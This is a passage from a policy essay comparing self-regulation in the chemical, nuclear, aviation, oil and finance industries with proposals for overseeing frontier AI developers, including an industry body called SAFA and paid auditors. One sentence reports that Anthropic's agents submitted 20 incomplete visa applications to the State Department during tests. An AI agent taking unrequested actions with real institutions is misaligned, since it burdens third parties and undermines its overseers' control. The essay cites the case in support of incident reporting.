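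| Intelligence about foreign attackers | Officials and the reviewers | Immediately; perhaps never for anyone else |

California's 2025 act contains a simple version of tiered access. Large developers may remove passages from the documents they publish to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe and justify each removal as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the full text for five years. The developer decides what to cut and could still remove too much, but a cleared reviewer could compare the published version with the full text.

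Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, delays publishing the details of what it finds. It gives the software's maker 90 days to repair a flaw, and normally publishes the details after that even if the maker has done nothing. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Since 2025 it has also named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without saying how to attack it. A company therefore can't keep a flaw secret just by failing to fix it. The method would not suit instructions for making a pathogen, which may stay dangerous indefinitely.

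These arrangements matter mainly for checking whether developers follow a norm. Deciding what the norm should be usually involves far fewer secrets. Legislators can discuss how quickly a company must report a breach, or whether a tester may block a release, without describing any attack. The facts of an incident are often safe to publish too. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Publishing that helped no attacker, and Clayton cites it as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

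Clayton also wants dialogue between companies and government to be "candid and comprehensive". Companies may well admit more mistakes in private, which is a reason to close a meeting about a particular incident, preferably with an outsider present who has a security clearance. It is a much weaker reason to close a discussion of what the law should require. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 makes roughly this distinction. It requires balanced membership and generally open meetings, but lets officials close the parts that deal with classified material. The act covers the president's science council. Courts have rarely enforced its requirement of balanced membership.

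## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Self-regulation has a mixed record in dangerous industries, though critics of the AI companies often say that it fails. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, America's nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and has a good reputation. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry later introduced Responsible Care, a programme under which companies promised to improve safety and cut pollution. Most studies of the programme have been unflattering.

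### How Responsible Care worked

The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived away from the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

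The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for an ongoing reduction in waste but did not specify an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but never had, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks also began with self-assessment.

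King and Lenox evaluated the programme using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies in Responsible Care improved more slowly than the rest. But because the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, the association could still truthfully point to great progress.

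### Why a simple comparison misleads

The slower improvement doesn't prove that the programme did harm. King and Lenox also found that companies were more likely to join if they polluted heavily for their size and type, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. Suppose old plants cut their pollution by 2% a year and modern plants by 6%, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. If 80 of every 100 member plants are old, but only 20 of every 100 other plants are, members will improve by 2.8% a year and the others by 5.2%. The programme would then look harmful even if it had no effect, and it would have looked successful if the cleanest companies had joined instead.

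One remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after it joined, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as old equipment. When King and Lenox did this, they no longer found a significant effect in either direction. But the comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied a different remedy to data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are facts that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs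 Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Once Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana is also in the programme, although that plant faced no pressure from New Jersey. By comparing many plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme, the researchers can estimate the effect of membership itself.

This method needs companies with several plants. To include companies with only one, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership offset three to four years of typical reductions.

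King and Lenox suggest that a pollution programme could increase pollution because membership can act as a smoke screen. Activists and officials can't easily tell good members from bad ones, so they put less pressure on all of them, and bad members can then make less effort to cut pollution.

The estimate assumes that Dow did not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant. If it did, the New Jersey pressure would have affected the Louisiana plant directly, and the instrument would be invalid. Statistical tests can detect some, but not all, such problems. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, also found no average change in pollution relative to plant size, and found an increase of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

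### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for the kind of company that joined, the economists estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

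The instrumental variable was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required plants to cut these pollutants, so a company that released a lot of them had less extra work to do if it joined the program. Equipment that reduces these emissions probably does little to prevent explosions inside the plant.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

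The estimate implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. The data contained only 304 accidents, and the estimate was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

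They explain the contrast with pollution by who benefits from prevention and how much it costs. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and raises its insurance and legal bills, and workers have every reason to help prevent one. Closer attention from managers can prevent many of these accidents. Reducing pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, mainly for the benefit of people outside it, and the law did not yet restrict several of the chemicals. AI developers likewise have more commercial reason to prevent harm to their customers than to strangers.

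### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced that members would need a certificate from an independent auditor. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the certification scheme started in 2005, every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and each certificate lasted three years.

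The final version of the study by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, so that an industry-wide trend isn't mistaken for an effect of the audits. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which covers 1,136 plants, found no significant effect on accidents either.

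The audits may have had a benefit that these results missed, because serious accidents are rare enough for a modest improvement to escape notice, and some members may have improved between 2002, when the audits were announced, and 2005, when they began. If the audits did achieve little, a plausible reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not how much it polluted, so a company with modest goals could pass. Audits of whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework will have the same weakness if the framework's requirements are too lax.

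### How INPO works

A panel that President Jimmy Carter appointed after Three Mile Island recommended creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Around 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, watch how people run the plant, discuss the problems with the utility's chief executive and rate the plant.

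INPO shares the ratings with the heads of the other utilities at a closed meeting. The head of a badly run plant must face people whose own plants might have to close if his had an accident. A bad rating can also cost money, because the utilities insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling that might also give its evaluations to insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

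Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

The limits of INPO's influence are clearest at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that belonged to Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 the utility's president, John Austin, sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written for the utility's directors about the plant's recent history (Austin, 1988).

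INPO's inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating, and by late 1986 it had improved only to a 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses later told the company that everybody in the control room had once been asleep, and that at other times operators had played video games or fought with rubber bands. Pate's chronology lists no INPO finding, before the shutdown, that operators were sleeping.

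Even then the utility resisted. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. When its inspectors presented their findings the following month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused to let INPO read the interviews until Pate insisted. In January 1988, Pate bypassed the executives and told the directors that the reorganisation would not solve the problem. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert quotes him as saying that "Major changes in the corporate culture at PECO are required".

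Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after sending the letter to the NRC. The utility also got a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, who later reported to the NRC on the company's efforts to restart the plant.

INPO therefore helped force out a utility's leaders, which no AI industry body could do today. But its private warnings had achieved little for more than two years while the plant was running. The directors acted only after a shutdown that had reportedly cost the company $58 million. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech (1988), wrote that the company needed substantial changes at all levels before it could restart the plant, so the directors could not just wait for INPO to stop pressing them.

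### Whether INPO made nuclear power safer

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that the organization had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission much the same, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010), but they had an interest in presenting INPO favorably.

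Economists can't test INPO's effect as they tested that of Responsible Care, because every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so later improvements can't all be attributed to INPO. The two programmes did differ, but the evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. The first comes from close observation by people who know the industry, and the second from data on thousands of plants, with a comparison group.

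### INPO's secrecy

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. It lets the NRC see them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them from a campaign group that requested them. This suggests that outside checks don't always have to be public. Staff are likely to tell an inspector more if they don't expect to see it in a newspaper, and a utility has less reason to dispute every criticism if nobody can use the report in a lawsuit.

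INPO's confidential findings reach several people who can act on them, including rival executives, the insurer and the regulator. The NRC also publishes its own inspection findings, so the public has another source of information on nuclear plants. At Peach Bottom, the president resigned only after the confidential letter had reached people outside the boardroom. Under the White House Accord, an AI developer's auditor has to report only to a committee of the developer's own board. Secrecy seems acceptable when a regulator can see the reports and has the power to respond, but much riskier when only the company sees them.

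### Why the results differed

A little algebra shows how the features of the two programmes fit together. Suppose a company would save *c* by skipping a precaution. Inspectors would notice with probability *p*, and the company would then pay a penalty *S*. Skipping the precaution also adds a probability *q* of a disaster that would cost the company *L*. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

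*pS* + *qL* > *c*.

Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million a year, and skipping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost the company $5 billion. The expected loss from skipping it is $5 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs. If inspectors would notice half the time, a penalty of more than $10 million would make the precaution worth taking. Inspection and penalties add to the company's incentive only when combined. This may be why auditors made so little difference to Responsible Care, whose only real penalty was expulsion, which members had little reason to expect.

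*L* includes only the company's own losses, but these can be large when one accident turns the public against the whole industry. This shared risk also gives companies a reason to watch each other, which explains the title of Rees's book.

Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think rather than what companies do. They also draw on Rees to explain why INPO had an easier task. It had fewer companies to deal with, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

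The table applies these conditions to frontier developers as of early December 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Moderate: the public blamed the whole industry for disasters, but rarely noticed one plant's routine pollution | Strong: an accident at one plant could close the others | Strong for a catastrophe, weak for smaller harms |
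| Little competition | No | Mostly yes | No: each gains by releasing first |
| Inspection | Self-assessment at first; from 2005, auditors who checked management systems | Regular visits by a common inspectorate with experts from other utilities | Some outside testing; auditors due by 31 December, but no common method |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | None under the White House Accord; undecided for SAFA |
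| Regulator in reserve | Agencies that enforced the law but not the codes | The NRC, which could close a plant | The EU and some states can impose penalties; no US agency routinely approves releases |

Frontier developers are most like nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and an accident at one could hurt them all. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they would own.

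In other respects, AI developers are closer to the chemical companies, and they compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million by delaying a model for more tests, and that skipping the tests adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $100 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, so the expected penalty must exceed $400 million to make testing the less expensive choice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, which is enough only if the chance of having to pay it is above two in three. A regulator with the power to take the model off the market, like the NRC's power over reactors, would work better, because the developer's loss would grow with the amount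 it hoped to earn from the model.

AI developers would also find INPO's inspections harder to copy. Utilities could lend each other experts because they had few secrets to protect from one another. When the oil industry considered its own version, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned of trouble with antitrust law and confidential techniques. Both problems are at least as serious for AI developers. A reactor changes little in the two years between inspections, whereas a developer may release several models in that time. Inspectors who stay inside the company, as Amodei has proposed, would therefore suit AI better than periodic visits. If they worked for an independent body, rivals would not need to see each other's models.

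The most important difference is the missing regulator, which an industry body can't supply for itself. The Oil Spill Commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that offshore drillers would not reduce their risks enough without effective government oversight, but also that oversight alone would not be enough. SAFA could still be useful without a regulator, particularly on accidents that hurt its own members. But Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO for two years even though the NRC regulated it, and a developer with a valuable model to release would have less reason to listen to SAFA.

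## Safety checks delegated to industry in aviation, offshore drilling and finance

Even a regulator with real powers may rely on the industry it oversees for much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees certify parts of their own designs. The Interior Department wrote the oil industry's standards into its drilling rules. Stockbrokers answer to FINRA, an industry-funded body that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

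### How aircraft makers certify their own designs

Before airlines can use a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so large manufacturers run units of employees whom the FAA authorises to make some of these findings on its behalf. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and can take them back, but the manufacturer pays the employees and decides whether to promote them. While the FAA was certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

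The case for delegation is mainly practical. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know their own aircraft better than a visiting official could. Defenders of the AI companies make similar arguments about testing models.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), relying on a single sensor went against long-standing engineering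 principles and an FAA requirement.

The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That plane also crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

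The table shows what Boeing knew before the crashes. It comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which calls the Boeing employees who act for the FAA "authorized representatives".

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes four seconds | Apparently nothing, though at least four representatives knew |
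| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | Apparently nothing; a representative agreed to the plan |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
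| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings | The representative did not pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the planes; a representative accepted a delay until 2020 | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

Boeing had a large financial incentive to play down MCAS. If the FAA had required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane. Southwest had firm orders for 200 planes and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

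In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents may not have been typical, but even a much lower figure would be worrying because their job was to represent the regulator.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee accepted that the representatives broke no rule by not reporting some information. For example, Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction. That weakens the evidence against individuals, but it makes the case against the system stronger, since an aircraft could apparently pass every required check without the regulator knowing a vital fact.

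In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The two pilots were dealing with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, and a manufacturer could mislead a regulator in this way even if the regulator delegated nothing.

The FAA also made poor decisions on matters it had not delegated. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. The House Transportation Committee also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

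The committee called this regulatory capture. Its claim comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's tests than most claims of capture in AI do, because the law makes safety the FAA's job and the committee had internal documents. But a manager can overrule an engineer for good technical reasons, so each case needs its own evidence.

### Delegation and the fall in accident rates

The best defence of delegation is that flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating safety checks. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed per boarding in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022 the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both MAX crashes.

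This is strong evidence that delegation is compatible with a very good safety record. It doesn't show that delegation helped, since engines, simulators, collision warnings and air traffic control all improved over the same period. Aviation also has checks that don't depend on the manufacturer. A separate public agency investigates American crashes, and pilots can report near misses without much fear of punishment. Foreign regulators can also refuse to accept an American decision, as when China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

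AI developers face few of these checks, so they can't cite aviation's record as evidence that delegation works on its own. The FAA also has decades of crash data to help it decide which findings it can safely delegate, while nobody has comparable data on frontier models.

### The 2020 reform and delegation since

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including what they learn after certification. The FAA approves each member of a company's unit and assigns its own advisers to them. It may not delegate findings about new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also prohibits companies from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

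These provisions closely match the failures in the table, but a legal ban on interference is hard to enforce inside a company. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

A month before that report, a panel had blown off a new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, though nobody died. The FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build but kept delegating checks to the company, renewing the authority of Boeing's unit for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume certifying some individual planes as safe to fly, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which allowed officials to compare Boeing's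 inspections with their own.

### The American Petroleum Institute and Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The Interior Department's drilling regulator had adopted dozens of standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, as federal rules. This saved the regulator work and gave it access to expertise. But API also lobbied on the same subjects and had spent more than $4.8 million on federal lobbying, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011).

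A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute's (API) reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist". ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* quotes the commission's finding that API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules might raise costs. A trade association's weak standards usually affect only the companies that choose to follow them, but API's also weakened the law.

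API's Erik Milito replied that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). This is a fair objection to the commission's broadest conclusion, that the mistakes of three companies cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry (quoted by Rusch, in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). It is weaker against the finding about API, because that finding rested on API's record of opposing rules and on the commission's discussions with the industry.

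The regulator was not equipped to correct API's standards. The commission's chief counsel found that the regulator's staff lacked the training or experience to judge the overall safety of a project like this one, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). The table includes some of the commission's proposals, which the same document summarises.

| Proposal | What followed | How far it met the proposal |
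|---|---|---|
| An independent safety agency within the Interior Department | A new safety bureau in 2011, separate from the offices that lease the seabed and collect royalties | Partly: it removed a conflict of interest, but the interior secretary still controls the bureau |
| A new industry safety institute, which companies must join or else accept audits | The Center for Offshore Safety, which API founded in 2011 | Mostly not: the institute belongs to the lobbyist |
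| Outside audits of safety management every three to five years | A 2013 rule requiring them every three years | Mostly, but API's centre accredits the auditors |
| Fees from companies to pay for regulation | Higher inspection fees | Partly |
| A much higher limit on liability for spills | An adjustment for inflation in 2014, from $75 million to about $134 million | Barely |

The commission had wanted an institute like INPO, which is not a lobbying organisation. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels, and its *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role* complained that the industry was going ahead with API in charge anyway. API argued that it could keep its safety work separate from its lobbying. This separation may help, but the same member companies still fund both the safety work and the lobbying.

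A 2010 federal rule requires companies to follow a recommended practice for safety management that API wrote. API's centre also approves the auditors who check whether companies comply.

By December 2011 the Interior Department had issued stricter rules and companies had developed new equipment for containing spills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011). No comparable blowout occurred in American waters in the following decade, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

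The Frontier Model Forum and SAFA could have the same problem as API, because they would write standards for the same risks their members lobby on. If a government adopts those standards as law, it should at least have staff who can tell when a standard is too weak.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA, the model for SAFA, is a private organisation that firms must generally join to trade shares and bonds for the American public. It writes rules, examines firms and investigates complaints. It can fine brokers, suspend them or ban them from the industry. Member firms fund it through fees.

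Two features are meant to keep FINRA from serving only its members. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board, and the SEC supervises it. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties.

The outside majority is not a complete safeguard. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports concerns about "composition drift", in which public board members acquire new conflicts of interest over time. For example, a retired professor with no ties to the industry might join a board and later take an industry consulting contract.

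*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) is the largest study of how brokers behave under this system, and its findings are mixed for FINRA. It used FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's penalty or a settlement with a customer. About a third of those were repeat offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

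Employers punished misconduct fairly strictly, and about half the advisers who committed it lost their jobs. But 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year, so about 72% overall stayed in the industry. Those who changed firms tended to join ones that employed more advisers with similar records. The share of advisers with misconduct records was more than one in seven at some large firms and less than one in a hundred at others.

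These figures don't show that FINRA performs worse than a government agency would, because Egan and colleagues had no similar group of advisers under a different kind of regulator. The figures may also include settlements that involved no wrongdoing, and they miss misconduct that never came to light. But repeat offences are a reasonable test of an organisation that can ban people, and the results suggest that FINRA too often left it to firms to decide whether an offender should work again. In 2021 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that can require firms with many past offenders to set aside money for future claims.

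FINRA deserves some credit for making the evidence against it public. It puts brokers' disciplinary records online, where customers can look up an adviser and economists can study the whole industry. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was more common at firms with ordinary retail customers and in places with older or less educated populations, so they think many customers don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Publishing AI safety test results would have a similar limit unless someone with the skill and power to act on them was reading them.

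### How SAFA compares with FINRA

SAFA's planners have adopted some of FINRA's functions but, so far, few of the features that make FINRA accountable. The table is based on reports by Stan and 李, and on The Straits Times for Hassabis's views on funding.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
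| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most of them | No outside approval reported |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not announced |
| Funding | Member firms | Not announced; Hassabis wanted mostly industry money |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Support for outside testers and accreditation of auditors; may also run tests |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
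| Public records | Brokers' disciplinary histories | Rules for reporting incidents; publication unclear |

Membership and penalties matter most, and they depend on each other. A broker expelled by FINRA can't legally continue in the business, but a developer expelled by SAFA could release its model the next day. Hassabis's July proposal would eventually have fixed this by making review a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which only a government can do. Developers would have submitted models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

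US law may also prevent Congress from later giving an unsupervised SAFA such power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may exercise government power only under a public agency's supervision.

SAFA would also depend more on each member for money than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive the loss of almost any of them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared SAFA's costs equally, any of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving. A long-term funding agreement or legally required fees would make it easier for SAFA to publish an unwelcome finding.

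Some of the people reportedly under consideration for senior roles could stand up to the companies. 李 names Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice as candidates for the leadership, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser. Another possible adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. Distinguished appointees would help, but FINRA's rule requiring a public majority stays in place when individual appointees leave.

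An AI oversight body modeled exactly on FINRA would have a harder job than FINRA does. FINRA's examiners can check a firm's accounts and trades against detailed rules developed over decades. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a body with early access to all of them would be a major target for spies.

### Delegating work and delegating judgement

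In all three industries, companies did work that the authorities could not easily have done themselves, such as running tests and keeping records. The more serious problems arose when companies also judged what was important, what was safe enough or who could be trusted. Boeing, for example, did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. That classification would have attracted more scrutiny from the FAA, so Boeing's error also affected what the FAA examined.

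AI safety frameworks delegate judgement in a similar way, because the developer sets the capability levels that trigger safeguards and decides whether a model has reached them. A public authority could define the levels itself and still leave the testing to the developer.

Whoever runs a test also chooses the conditions and decides which results to mention, so work and judgement are not completely separate. Even if the FAA had kept every final decision about the MAX, it would not have known about the test pilot's 10 seconds. An authority that delegates testing therefore needs a right to all results, including failed tests, and should repeat some tests without warning. It also needs enough skilled staff to notice when something is missing.

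In aviation, the manufacturer does most of the testing, and the FAA can refuse to certify the plane. OpenAI's June blueprint almost reverses these roles, with CAISI testing the models and the developer making the decision. The aviation arrangement probably uses scarce public experts better, since examining evidence usually takes fewer people than producing it.

The Council on Foreign Relations article also proposes dividing the funding by task. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would protect the definitions better than FINRA's funding does, though someone else would have to pay for them.

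## Whether auditors paid by developers can be independent

Most plans for outside checks on AI developers let the developers hire the checkers. In an article for Fortune (2026), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, support one such plan. They point out that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials, and that public companies don't certify their own accounts. So far, AI auditing is much more like accounting, where a company hires and pays its auditors, than like drug regulation, where a public agency judges the trials.

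### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer has failed a safety requirement. If the auditor reports the failure, the developer drops the auditor with probability *q*, and the auditor loses future business worth *V*. If the auditor hides the failure, somebody finds out with probability *p*, and the auditor loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and damaged reputation. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

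*pL* > *qV*.

Let *V* be $5 million, *q* 0.5, *L* $20 million and *p* 0.05. Reporting then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average and hiding costs $1 million, so hiding is $1.5 million cheaper. The table shows three ways to reverse this. Under random assignment, a public body picks each developer's auditor by lot, so an auditor can't lose its next job by writing a harsh report. A back-check is a second inspection that tests whether the auditor's report was true.

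| Change | Expected cost of hiding | Expected cost of reporting | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $2.5 million | Hide, by $1.5 million |
| Random assignment (*q* = 0) | $1 million | $0 | Report, by $1 million |
| Back-checks (*p* = 0.2) | $4 million | $2.5 million | Report, by $1.5 million |
| Larger penalties (*L* = $60 million) | $3 million | $2.5 million | Report, by $0.5 million |

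An auditor's independence also depends on how many clients it has. An accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1% of its revenue if one leaves, but it could lose many of the others after a scandal. An AI evaluator with five equal clients loses 20% if one leaves, so it has more reason to keep each of them happy. Tech Policy Press warns that many organisations that assess AI are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

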